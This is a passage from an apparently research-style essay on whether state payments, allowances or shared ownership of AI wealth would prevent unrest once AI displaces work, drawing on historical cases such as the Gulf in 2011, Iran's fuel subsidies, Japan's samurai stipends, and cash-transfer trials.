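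### The Gulf in 2011

When protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, the Gulf monarchies quickly offered their citizens money. Kuwait had already promised each citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and free basic food for more than a year. Saudi Arabia announced two packages together worth about $130 billion, or nearly $7,000 per citizen, although much of this was for housing that would take years to build. The packages also included bonuses for state employees, unemployment benefits and 60,000 jobs in the security forces.

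Saudi Arabia had no mass uprising, but the money may not have been the reason. Activists called for a "day of rage" on 11 March. Senior clerics condemned protest, police filled the streets, and hardly anyone came. The king had announced a first package in February, but he didn't announce the larger one, worth about $93 billion, until a week after the planned protest. Only the first could have helped to keep people at home. Members of the Shia minority in the oil-producing Eastern Province, who complained of discrimination, protested anyway.

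Kuwaitis received the payments and still protested. In November 2011 a crowd angry about alleged bribes to members of parliament broke into the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned within two weeks. Larger demonstrations followed in 2012 over a change to the electoral law. But the protesters wanted a different government and did not seek to end the monarchy. The payments may therefore have limited people's demands more than their willingness to protest.

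Bahrain's king gave each family 1,000 Bahraini dinars, about $2,650, on 11 February. Protests began three days later and soon drew tens of thousands of people, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. In March, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support the government, which cleared the protesters' camp. An independent commission counted 35 deaths by mid-April.

Bahrain had less oil money per citizen than its neighbours, but the more important difference was probably political. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia, while the ruling family is Sunni and recruited few Shia into the army and police. Many protesters wanted an elected government and an end to discrimination, and a grant to each household provided neither. This fits Justino's point that inequality between groups is more dangerous than inequality between individuals. If a transfer economy paid everybody the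 same but reserved office and ownership for one recognisable group, its politics might look more like Bahrain's than Kuwait's.

Three countries are too few to separate the effects of money, religion, policing and foreign troops, but their experience is evidence against the idea that a hurried payment will stop a protest movement that already has other demands.

### Losing the right to be paid

Regular payments also give rulers something to take away. A Kuwaiti's claim to a state job, free health care and subsidised housing depends on citizenship, which the government can revoke. In 2014, after opposition protests, it revoked the citizenship of a newspaper owner and a former member of parliament, among others.

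The government has since used this power on a much larger scale. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and a year later the news agency AFP counted about 37,000 people, or about one in forty Kuwaitis, who had lost their citizenship since the previous August. At least 26,000 of them were women, most of whom had become citizens by marrying Kuwaiti men. The government said it was correcting fraud and illegal dual nationality, and it later promised that many of the women would keep some benefits.

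Most of these people were not known opponents, so the campaign is weak evidence that Kuwait uses citizenship to punish dissent. It is better evidence of how much a person can lose through one official decision. Kuwaiti courts have generally refused to review decisions about nationality. People who see neighbours lose their citizenship may become more careful about what they say, whatever the official reason for the decision.

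A worker fired for protesting can look for another job. In a transfer economy there would be few other employers, and the state might be the only source of income. The threat of losing that income would work best against individuals. Stopping the payments of a hundred organisers might frighten everybody else, but stopping the payments of a million people would give them a shared grievance and little more to lose.

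### Budget cuts and unrest

In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) compared changes in government spending with the number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in newspapers in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. A country averaged fewer than 1.4 of these incidents in years when spending rose, 2.7 when spending fell by more than 3 percent of GDP, and about four when it fell by 5 percent or more.

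Recessions can cause both budget cuts and anger, so Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth, population, type of government and permanent differences between countries. An additional spending cut of 2.5 percent of GDP was then associated with 0.16 more incidents a year per 10 million people. That is about a fifth of the average, or about one extra incident a year in a country of 60 million. Tax rises had no detectable effect.

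This estimate may be too low, because governments that expect riots may avoid making cuts. To correct for this, Ponticelli and Voth predicted each country's spending from what its neighbours had done the year before, since governments tend to copy their neighbours. They left out neighbours with unrest, because protest might have spread across the border. By this method, the same cut led to 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people, about ten times the first estimate. Such a large gap calls for caution, especially since neighbours' policies predict a country's own spending only moderately well and might also affect unrest in other ways. The evidence that cuts cause unrest is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

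Most of the additional incidents were riots, demonstrations and general strikes, not assassinations or attempted revolutions. The link appeared only in democracies and was weak under more autocratic governments, where fear may have kept people at home or foreign newspapers may have missed some protests. The link was also stronger where more people had telephones, which make it easier to organise. Earlier research that Ponticelli and Voth cite found that governments typically do not lose votes after cutting spending, so the protesters may be a minority.

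People often protest against cuts before they lose any money. On 15 November 1995, the French prime minister Alain Juppé presented parliament with a plan for cuts, and most of that year's protests against the plan came in the following weeks. Italians protested in October and November 1994 against pension and benefit cuts that were due the next year.

These examples suggest why cutting a government payment could be more dangerous than an equal loss of wages. AI replaces workers firm by firm, but when a finance minister cuts an allowance, all the recipients learn of the loss on the same day and know who decided on it. They then need much less organisation to act together.

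The sums would also be larger. If allowances made up half of GDP, a 10 percent cut in everyone's payment would equal 5 percent of GDP. European countries had nearly three times as much unrest in years with cuts of that size as in years when spending rose. The comparison is rough, because European governments also cut public services and jobs, and the French protesters of 1995 included civil servants and utility workers, who could strike.

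Alaska pays almost all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, typically $1,000 to $2,000 each. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay on sharing the wealth from AI, Yelizarova points out that the state can reduce this dividend because it is set by an ordinary law and residents do not own the fund that pays it. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, to $1,022. Alaskans did not riot, but the dividend became a leading issue in state politics, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore it. Most Alaskans also had wages or pensions, so the cut threatened their living standards less than it would have if the dividend had been their whole income.

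### Iran's two price rises

Iran raised fuel prices sharply in 2010 and again in 2019, with very different results. In December 2010 the government removed most of its subsidies on energy and bread. Rationed petrol became four times as expensive, and diesel about nine times as expensive. To compensate, the government paid almost every Iranian 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. It deposited the first payments in people's bank accounts before prices rose, and they were worth more than a quarter of the median household's income. There was little protest, though police were deployed in large numbers and the state had crushed a large opposition movement the year before.

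The payment stayed at 455,000 rials while prices multiplied. By November 2019 it was worth about $4 at the market exchange rate. That month, without warning, the government raised the price of rationed petrol by half and tripled the price of petrol beyond the ration. It promised new payments to most households, but this time the price rise came first. Protests spread to about a hundred cities within days. Security forces killed more than 300 people, according to Amnesty International. The government shut down the internet for almost a week, stayed in power and kept the new prices.

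American sanctions and a deep recession also made 2019 a worse time to raise prices, so the shrunken payment cannot explain the whole difference. But the two episodes suggest that people will accept a large loss if they have already received something of similar value. They also show how a government can cut a payment without announcing it, by letting inflation reduce its value. Because this happens gradually, there is no single day on which to protest, but people are left with less protection against a sudden loss.

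### When riots raise payments

Payments may prevent riots, but governments can also expand them in response to riots. *The squeaky wheel gets the grease* (2022) examined social assistance, meaning cash, food or free health care for the poor, in 54 countries between 2002 and 2015. After years with more riots, assistance tended to reach a larger share of the population, most clearly two years later. General strikes and peaceful demonstrations showed no such link, and neither unemployment nor the level of democracy predicted coverage.

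The study interprets this as containment, meaning that governments extend help to the poor when the poor seem dangerous. The idea goes back to Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who argued that the United States expanded relief in response to the urban riots of the 1960s and that relief shrinks again once order returns. The study also found that governments acted on the World Bank's advice about social policy only when there had been riots.

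The evidence is correlational and includes estimates for some missing years. It covers how many people received help, not how much each person got. The link was also stronger in middle-income countries than in the rich ones where AI is most advanced.

Still, this reverse effect makes it hard to judge whether payments work. If governments expand assistance where riots are common, a simple comparison of countries could make assistance look useless or harmful. If riots usually die down by themselves, a government that pays after a riot will seem to have bought peace even if the payment had no effect. The Gulf payments of 2011 raise the same problem, because the rulers paid when they were most afraid of unrest.

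The result also suggests that people living on transfers might have more influence than their lack of jobs implies. They could not strike, but in these countries riots apparently led to wider assistance and strikes did not. If the same held in a transfer economy, recipients might learn that violence works, and payments meant to buy quiet could encourage more riots.

### The samurai lose their stipends

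Japan once had a class that lived on state payments. The samurai were hereditary warriors, but after two centuries of peace most were administrators or had little to do. Each household received a stipend measured in rice and set by rank. After a revolution in 1868, the new national government abolished the local lords' domains and took over the stipends. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, reports that about 400,000 samurai households, nearly 5 percent of the population, cost the state more than 30 percent of its spending.

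The government first invited samurai to exchange their stipends for interest-bearing bonds, but many refused. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory. Poorer samurai got relatively better terms, but the interest was too little for most households to live on, and some lost up to three-quarters of their yearly income. The government also took away their right to carry swords, and conscription had already ended their monopoly on military service. Because they lost income and status almost together, it is hard to say which loss made them angrier.

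Four major revolts broke out within a year. In the last and largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai fought under Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution who had left the government. The government won, but the war used up a large part of the state's budget.

Even if every rebel in Satsuma came from a different household, more than nine in ten samurai households took no part. Yamada argues that this was because the government found new positions for the people who would have made the best rebel leaders. By one estimate, about 30 percent of former samurai got posts in the new state, where they initially held nearly 80 percent of public jobs. Others became teachers or opened schools. The government also lent former samurai money to start businesses. Of 342 state-supported projects in one survey, 46 percent did well financially, 19 percent did badly and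 the rest had mixed results.

More than half of samurai households eventually had an income from state employment or business. Many others became poor, but they tended to lack the money and skills to organise a rebellion. As further precautions, the government did not offer former samurai new careers in the army, and in 1877 it reduced the land tax, partly so that landowners would not support the rebels.

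Some of this help came too late to explain why most samurai did not join the 1877 rebellion. The samurai also came from some 250 to 300 domains and had no common organisation, so the army could defeat each revolt in turn. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can survive abolishing the income of a large armed class, but weaker evidence about which policies made this possible.

### Did bank shares keep the peace?

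The political economist Saumitra Jha thinks finance also helped. Samurai could use their bonds to found banks, as he explains in an interview with Singh (2026), *Saumitra Jha On Using Finance To Build Social Cohesion*. Bonds had to make up 80 percent of a new bank's capital, and the other 20 percent had to be money from non-samurai. A samurai who owned part of a bank that lent to silk merchants would profit if trade flourished and lose if the state backing his bonds collapsed. Jha told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the samurai most likely to resist became bankers and so "didn't want to go around marauding".

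*Swords into Bank Shares* (Jha 2012) reports that the number of bank branches rose from 7 to 150 between 1876 and 1878. In 1878 former samurai and nobles owned more than three-quarters of the bank stock. But only 29,360 of them owned any, while about 311,000 former samurai had received bonds, so fewer than one in ten bondholders can have owned bank stock. Those who did may have been the most influential. The nobles also had their own bank, the largest in the country, which helped pay for the war against the Satsuma rebels.

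The revolts ended as the banks spread, but also after the army had crushed the largest one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare places where samurai could easily get bank shares with similar places where they could not. Jha has been studying this with the economic historians Kris Mitchener and Masanori Takashima. In 2026 he described the research on Japan as still under way, so for now his account is a plausible interpretation of an effect that has not been measured. The bonds do seem to have had lasting economic effects. Basco and Tang found that areas with more bonds per person and early access to railways later moved faster from farming into services.

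Jha's statistical evidence comes from the English Civil War of the 1640s, and it complicates the idea that ownership keeps people politically quiet. He studied 548 members of the parliament that fought King Charles I. Some owned shares in companies that traded overseas. The king could revoke these companies' charters or raise customs duties. On Jha's most cautious estimate, shareholders were at least 12.5 percentage points more likely to side with Parliament. He calculates that without the shares most members would have supported the king.

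Rich or adventurous men might have been more likely both to buy shares and to rebel. Jha therefore also used the excitement after Francis Drake captured Spanish treasure in 1585, because men who came of age soon afterwards were unusually likely to invest. The results for support in the war are in the same direction but less precise. If he is right, shares give people a reason to support whichever side will protect their property, which was the government in Japan and the rebels in England.

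Experiments by Jha and Moses Shayo suggest that even small holdings can change opinions. The researchers gave participants $50 to $100 of shares to invest. This increased support for the peace process in Israel and for staying in the European Union in Britain. The researchers decided at random who got shares, so the shares probably caused the change. But the experiments measured opinions, and nobody knows whether people who depended on shares for their whole income would react the same way.

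### An allowance or a share?

These cases suggest that the differences between proposals for sharing the wealth from AI are important. Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, list universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, among the main proposals. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, argue instead for giving everyone an ownership stake in the technology. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider changes to how capital is taxed and who owns it, and stress how uncertain the economic effects of AI are.

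The table compares some payments that governments have actually made.

| Payment | How its value changes | Who can reduce it | Can the recipient sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai stipend | With the price of rice | The government | No |
| Samurai bond | Falls when prices rise | The government, by defaulting or causing inflation | Yes |
| Iranian cash payment | Falls when prices rise | The government, by doing nothing | No |
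| Alaskan dividend | With the fund's earnings and yearly political decisions | The state government | No |
| Eastern Cherokee dividend | With casino revenue | The tribe, within limits set by tribal law | No |
| Russian privatisation voucher | With the price that buyers offer | Nobody, once exchanged for shares, short of expropriation | Yes |

People judge a payment mainly against what they had before. Iranians accepted much higher fuel prices while the payment was large, and many samurai found the interest on their bonds a poor replacement for a stipend. Professionals who lost their careers to AI and received an allowance near the poverty line would face a much bigger drop than any in Ponticelli and Voth's data. Their children, who had never earned a salary, would be more likely to compare this year's payment with last year's.

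The payment also needs a rule for how it grows. Suppose each citizen gets $20,000 a year, either as an allowance or as a 4 percent dividend on $500,000 of shares in AI companies. If the companies' profits and dividends double, the shareholder gets $40,000, but the allowance rises only if the government raises it. If competition halves the profits, the shareholder gets $10,000, and the allowance stays the same as long as the state can afford it. An allowance would therefore lead to regular political fights over its size. Shares would lead to fewer, but a stock market crash could cut nearly everyone's income at once.

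Such a crash might provoke less unrest than a budget cut because it would have no obvious culprit. But people with no other income would probably all demand at the same time that the government make up the loss.

Shares are harder to take away than an allowance, so ownership would make it riskier for a government to punish individual protesters. That protection depends on strong courts, though, and the government could still tax the dividends. Yelizarova describes an arrangement between share ownership and an allowance. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Members can't sell their claim to the payments, but tribal law protects it.

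People who can sell their shares may end up with none. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few oligarchs acquired much of the wealth. Yelizarova thinks that Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme because it explained the scheme to the public and had a more stable economy, though managers later looted some of the Czech investment funds. Even if only 2 percent of the remaining owners sold all their shares each year, about half the population would own nothing after 35 years.

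A ban on selling would prevent this, but a share that its owner can't sell is worth only the dividends it pays. If the founders of an AI company kept most of the votes, they could reinvest the profits and pay no dividends. The citizens would then depend on the founders much as people on an allowance depend on the government.

Ownership would also change who people saw as their opponents. People on an allowance would gain from higher taxes on AI companies and might support a politician who attacked the owners. People with shares would lose income if the state taxed or restricted the companies, so they might defend the companies against the government, as the English shareholders defended theirs against the king. So widespread ownership seems likely to protect the economic order better than it protects any particular government.

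During the transition, a government could copy Japan and give shares to people as they lost their careers, starting with those best able to lead a revolt. It could copy the rest of Japan's policy only in part. Many former samurai became officials, teachers and businessmen, which gave them rank as well as income, but the state would have far fewer such posts to offer if AI did most of the work.

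## What income without work does not replace

If people who lose their careers to AI receive an income but no new positions, they might still lose the rank, purpose and companionship that came with their jobs. It is unclear how much resentment would remain if that income were generous.

### What workers say they would accept

*What is Work For?* (2026), by Julian Jacobs of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Workers rated the importance of nine aspects of their working lives, such as pay, a sense of purpose and recognition from others. Jacobs used eight of these ratings to sort 6,224 workers into four groups by what they valued most.

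The survey also asked respondents what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit their job. Offers started at 60 percent and rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120 percent. It separately asked what they would do if they lost their job and had a basic income, and let them choose several activities.

| What they value most | Share of workers | Median income needed to quit, as a share of salary | Would refuse even 120 percent | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for family |
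|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Company and belonging | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

About three-quarters of all workers would quit if they could receive their full salary without working, and slightly more than half would quit for 80 percent of it. One in five would keep working even if offered 120 percent to quit. These shares are nearly the same among low and high earners, so wanting more than money from a job is not limited to well-paid professionals.

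The size of the groups depends partly on how Jacobs treated ties. About a third of the 6,224 workers gave equal top ratings to two or three kinds of reward. When pay was one of the tied rewards, Jacobs often placed the worker in one of the other groups. In principle, up to 58 percent of workers, rather than the 26 percent in the table, could have rated pay at least as highly as anything else.

Jacobs expected people who value more than pay to ask for more money. In the model behind the survey, the guaranteed income that a worker needs is

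salary + (what the job gives besides money − what life without it would give) ÷ value of an extra dollar

People who value the work itself ask for slightly more than otherwise similar people who work mainly for pay. The difference is 2 to 6 percent of salary, depending on how the analysis treats those who refused every offer. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $1,100 to $3,500 a year.

Status-driven workers ask for the least money to quit. Even if money cannot buy standing, this can happen when they expect a secure income to let them pursue work that would give them more standing than their current job. Suppose a manager earns $60,000 a year and values the standing her job gives her at $5,000 a year. If she thinks a secure income would let her found a company and gain standing worth $20,000 a year, she would quit for $45,000 ($60,000 + $5,000 − $20,000). More than half of status-driven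 workers would look for paid work or start a business, and they are the group most confident of finding another job as good as their own.

Jacobs acknowledges that status-driven workers' plans are only part of the explanation. After adjustment for age, country and other characteristics, 49 percent of them would seek paid work or start a business, compared with 47 percent of those who value company or the work itself. The result is also less surprising when the analysis includes people who refused every offer, because status-driven workers then no longer ask for significantly less than those who work for pay.

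If AI left the manager unable to found a company or gain standing in any other way, the same formula would give $65,000, more than her salary. The survey cannot show that ambitious people would be cheap to satisfy in a transfer economy, because respondents considered leaving one job by choice while other jobs still existed and everyone else kept working.

Danes were twice as likely as Americans to be status-driven (22 percent against 11 percent) and half as likely to work mainly for pay. Perhaps people care more about status when they feel financially secure, in which case a generous allowance would lead more people to compete for status. But India, with a much weaker welfare state, had the largest share of status-driven workers, at 27 percent. The Indian sample was mostly urban graduates, and four countries are too few to settle the question.

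Age may matter more for the later state. Among workers under 30, those who value the work itself did not ask for significantly more than those who work for pay. The gap was largest among people over 55. If people become attached to work by doing it, those who never have a career may miss work less.

### Does losing purpose make politics look rigged?

In Britain, the survey also asked whether the economic and political system is rigged to serve the rich and powerful. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to agree, but those who expected AI to replace their own job were not. The link with expected harm to the industry was strongest among status-driven workers, though the differences between the four groups could be due to chance. Jacobs therefore has evidence that fear for an industry goes with distrust of the system, but not that status or purpose matters more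 than pay here.

Across all four countries, people who valued status or the work itself were slightly less likely to support right-wing populist parties if they expected AI to harm their industry. This finding does not fit well with the European research linking status loss to support for the radical right, although expecting harm is different from having suffered it.

Jacobs stresses that these are correlations. Someone who already thinks the system is rigged may expect AI to do harm because of that belief. The answers about quitting are also only stated choices, and a person who turns down 120 percent of her salary in a survey might accept it if the money were real.

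### Paid work against cash in a refugee camp

Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority who fled mass killings in Myanmar in 2017, live on aid in camps in Bangladesh and cannot legally take formal jobs. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that randomly divided 745 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group earned about $5.30 a week by recording their neighbours' daily activities, typically for two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Another group received the same amount without the work, as a fee for answering a short weekly survey. A control group answered the survey for $0.60.

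The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three similar measures into an index of wellbeing. Paid work raised the index by 0.21 compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance, even though the payment could at least double a refugee's weekly consumption. The effect of work on depression was nearly as large as the difference in depression between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence and those who had not.

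After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week, and about 70 percent were willing to work it for no pay. About 55 percent preferred unpaid work even to an easy survey that paid about $2.50, roughly what the average refugee had in savings. Nearly everyone who accepted the extra week completed the work.

Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the benefit came from company, a fixed schedule or relief from boredom. Self-respect within the family seems to have mattered more. Refugees ranked themselves against the most respected member of their family. Men placed themselves higher when they had work and lower when they received only cash, while women placed themselves higher in both cases. Standing in the wider community mattered less. Perhaps the job let men see themselves as providers again, while the cash felt like a handout, but the experiment did not vary the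 two separately.

The camps give some reason to think that people would feel this loss even if nobody worked and no man could compare himself with a brother who earned a wage. Only 11 percent of the refugees had worked in the previous month, so joblessness was already normal, yet 78 percent showed signs of depression. But the refugees had also lost their homes. They had grown up in a society where men provided for their families, so their experience is better evidence about people whom AI displaces than about those born afterwards. The job was also short, light and new to them, and the study did not measure whether either payment changed anybody's politics.

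### Large payments to people who could still work

Cash improved wellbeing much more in Germany. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with about 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had below-average incomes. The money raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations and the sense of purpose in life by 0.25. Most of the overall gain in wellbeing remained 18 months after the last payment.

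Money can therefore increase a sense of purpose, but the recipients did not stop working. Bohmann and colleagues think continuing to work probably helped, because a job also provides a structure for the day, social contact, a shared purpose, status and activity, which the psychologist Marie Jahoda identified as the benefits of work besides pay. The trial shows how an allowance affects people who can combine it with a job, which most people in a transfer economy could not do.

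In a similar American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50. Mental health did not improve measurably. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American payments had less effect because recipients typically shared them with a household of three.

The American payments hardly changed people's politics either. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found no effect on participation, trust in government or support for democracy, and little effect on what policies people wanted. There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, and even to think the state should require it of people it helps. If that held more widely, people who received an allowance might still not feel they could do without jobs.

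*Key Findings*, OpenResearch's summary of the trial it ran, reports that recipients felt slightly warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. Non-profit organisations paid for the trial, so recipients had no politician to thank for the payments or to blame when they ended. With a state allowance they would, and the political effects could be much larger.

In a trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month without conditions. About 173,000 others received ordinary benefits of roughly the same amount, which they could lose if they stopped looking for work. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen found in *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (2024) that removing the conditions raised turnout in municipal elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36 percent. The effect persisted in a national election after the trial ended.

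Extra income does not seem to explain the rise in turnout, because turnout rose among people who stayed unemployed but not among those who found a job and kept the payment on top of their wages. Surveys suggest that recipients trusted politics more and felt more able to influence it. Dignified treatment by the state may therefore restore part of what people lose with a job. The rise closed only about a seventh of the gap with all eligible voters, whose turnout was 57.5 percent. Much of that gap may also have existed before people lost their jobs, since the unemployed tend to have less education.

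*Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that unconditional payments to American families made children from poorer homes more likely to vote as adults, but did not change how often their parents voted. People who grow up with such payments might therefore be more politically active than those who first receive them as adults.

### Retirement

Hundreds of millions of pensioners already live without work on regular payments, and most of them neither rebel nor despair. In a 2014 study, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb compared the life satisfaction of Germans before and after retirement. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied as before, while those who had been unemployed became considerably more satisfied, although they still had no work and their incomes changed little.

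The main change was that others no longer expected them to work. An unemployed man of 60 is breaking a norm that no longer applies to a pensioner of 66. This supports the view that much of the misery of unemployment comes from breaking that norm and would fade if society stopped expecting adults to work. The Rohingya experiment suggests otherwise, perhaps because the refugees had been forced out of work and their idea of a good husband or father had not changed.

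Pensioners also have advantages that displaced workers would lack. A retired surgeon's neighbours still think of her as a surgeon, and she could plan for her retirement. A surgeon whom AI replaces at 40 has had only half a career and has perhaps fifty years to fill. Someone who never works would not grieve for a lost career, but would also not have one to be proud of.

People tend to stay politically active after they retire. Older Americans vote more than younger ones, and the political scientist Andrea Campbell found in 2002 that poorer pensioners were especially active in defending Social Security, the public pension, because they depended on it most. People on a universal allowance would also have a common interest in defending a programme, so they might be demanding voters even if they were content with their lives.

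### Rank when jobs no longer sort people

Today strangers can roughly judge a person's social status from their job title. Without jobs, people would have to rely on other sources of status, most of which already exist.

| Ladder | How people could rise without a salary | What a high place gives besides respect |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Inheritance, marriage or luck | Control of companies, and money to use on other ladders |
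| Public office | Election, appointment or force | Power over laws, police and everybody's payments |
| A following | Holding people's attention | The ability to reach and mobilise many people |
| Sport and games | Talent and practice | Fame, and sometimes a following |
| Faith | Study, devotion and the trust of believers | Moral authority and a network of congregations |
| Family | Raising children and caring for relatives | Affection and help, but little power over strangers |

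One argument is that having many status ladders would reduce competition for status. On a single ladder, one person in ten can be in the top tenth. If there were six ladders, and a person's rank on one were unrelated to their rank on the others, about 47 percent of people would be in the top tenth of at least one. With twenty, about 88 percent would be. High rank would still be a positional good on each ladder, but people could care most about the one where they did well.

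People already do this to some extent. Jacobs cites the sociologist Lauren Valentino, who describes several competing hierarchies of prestige among occupations. A skilled carpenter may look down on a consultant who has never made anything, and the consultant may look down on the carpenter. Even more people can have standing within their families, because a mother can be indispensable to her own relatives without making any other mother less so to hers. The Rohingya experiment suggests that this kind of standing matters a great deal for wellbeing.

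The opposing argument is that the ladders are connected and unequal. Money buys coaching, publicity and time with influential people, so the same families might do well on several ladders. A place in the top tenth also means little if nobody outside the group respects it. Only some ladders give power over other people, so ambitious priests, celebrities and owners might use their success to enter politics.

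People have taken that route before. Imran Khan captained Pakistan's cricket team before he became prime minister, George Weah was a famous footballer before he became president of Liberia, and the comedian Beppe Grillo co-founded the party that came first in Italy's 2018 election. Sports fans can also become a political force. In Constantinople, where the state gave out free bread, supporters of rival chariot teams united in 532 and nearly overthrew the emperor Justinian.

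No society has tested either argument, since even aristocracies that despised work depended on other people's labour. Each may be right about different people. Most could probably find enough respect in a family, congregation or club, while a minority would want power, and politics would be the main place left to seek it. That would leave fewer discontented people, but it would not remove the most dangerous ones. The Chinese revolutionary groups, after all, recruited only a tiny fraction of the disappointed exam candidates.

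New ladders would also help younger people more than older ones. A child can start football or theology at seven, but a 45-year-old lawyer would start near the bottom of almost any ladder except politics, where her experience in arguing and negotiating would still be useful.

### Why unhappy people may stay at home

In the early 1930s Jahoda and her colleagues Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in political organisations. Most were resigned rather than rebellious. They were also very poor, since relief payments were small and ran out, so the loss of work was not the only cause of these changes. Still, Marienthal is a reason not to assume that idle, unhappy people will rebel.

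Revolt requires energy, some hope of success and someone to blame. Depression takes away the energy and the hope. People who feel useless may blame themselves, their families or nobody in particular, and they won't overthrow a government for making life seem pointless unless they think it did. In interviews during the American cash trial, participants who avoided politics spoke of stress, disillusionment and anger they wanted to keep out of their lives. One recipient told OpenResearch that "my personal peace is more important" than outside events.

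Loss of purpose might still help an existing movement recruit, because joining would offer company, a task and a rank. Someone with little to do might go to meetings for those reasons and adopt the movement's grievances later. But a choir or a volunteer fire brigade could meet the same needs, so recruitment would depend heavily on which group reached people first.

Improving people's lives could even make them more politically active. In Finland, unemployed people voted more when the state stopped checking on them and they felt more able to influence politics. Voting is far from revolt, but the result suggests that people kept on small, conditional payments might be quieter than people who felt respected. A government that wanted only to avoid unrest would then have a reason to leave people discouraged.

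## From grievance to power: strikes, soldiers and rival elites

Even angry and hopeful people seldom overthrow a government. They need others to join them and a way to hurt the rulers: a strike that stops production, soldiers who refuse to shoot, or an ally inside the ruling group. Turchin's political stress index measures how much pressure builds up, but not whether anyone can use it.

Most protests lead to little. *Protests* (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2023) analysed news reports of 1.2 million protest events worldwide between 1980 and 2020. It found 6,014 movements in which unusually widespread protest lasted at least ten days, and about 60 percent of these were over by day 15. On average, the number of cities protesting halved the day after a movement's peak and was less than a fifth of the peak three weeks later.

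Low incomes, inequality and youth unemployment were only weak predictors of protest in a given country and year, especially outside mature democracies. People who were interested in politics and discussed it with friends and family were much more likely to have protested. These findings suggest that hardship alone rarely leads people to protest. However, the comparisons follow countries from year to year, so they could miss the effect of something that changes slowly, such as social mobility.

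### When would a revolt pay?

In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish between power that comes from law and power that comes from force. A party that wins an election may govern even if it has no weapons. People without a vote may still influence their rulers if they could plausibly overthrow them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Nondemocratic Politics*, another chapter of the book, express this threat in a simple model. A small elite controls the government and decides how much of its income to share with the other citizens. If the citizens revolt, they take everything, but the upheaval destroys part of the country's income. A revolt pays for them if

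elite's share of income > share of income that a revolution would destroy

Suppose the elite receives 90 of every 100 dollars and the citizens share the other 10. A revolution that destroyed 40 would leave 60 for the citizens, so they would gain 50 by revolting. If the elite gave them 50 in transfers, they would have 60 either way and no motive to revolt. A revolution that destroyed 70 would leave them only 30, so a transfer of 20 would be enough. The table adds two other cases and leaves out the cost of collecting taxes.

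| Elite's income before transfers | Income a revolution would destroy | Transfer that removes the motive | Citizens' income with the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 90 | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 |

In the first two rows, the citizens end up with the same income, although they earn four times as much in the first row as in the second, because the elite has to top up their earnings to what they would have after a revolution. By this logic, AI could abolish wages without making people poorer, provided that their threat to revolt stayed as strong. If the threat weakened, the elite could concede less.

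Revolts always succeed in the model, so Acemoglu and Robinson also use the destruction figure loosely to represent how hard a revolt is to organise. Better surveillance or a more reliable army would therefore have the same effect as moving down the table.

AI could reduce or increase the destruction itself. Revolutionaries who seized factories often lost the managers and engineers who knew how to run them, whereas automated factories might keep producing for whoever took them over. But the owners might be able to lock the software, erase it or move it abroad.

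The model includes only income. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that people also have ideological reasons to prefer one regime to another, but they think material consequences matter more. The Chinese exam candidates of 1905 give us reason to doubt this, since some seem to have revolted because they had lost the chance to gain rank. Transfers that removed the motive shown in the table might not have satisfied them.

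### Why people wait for others to act

A person who joins a revolt risks prison or death and gives up time and perhaps earnings. If it succeeds, people who stayed home benefit too. One more participant rarely decides the outcome, so each person does better by letting others take the risk, even if everyone wants the revolt to succeed.

Cantoni and colleagues describe an experiment in Hong Kong in which potential protesters became less likely to go to a protest when they learned that more of their fellow citizens were going than they had thought, and more likely to go when they learned that fewer were. But another Hong Kong study found that people who went to one protest were much more likely to go to the next, apparently because they had made friends there.

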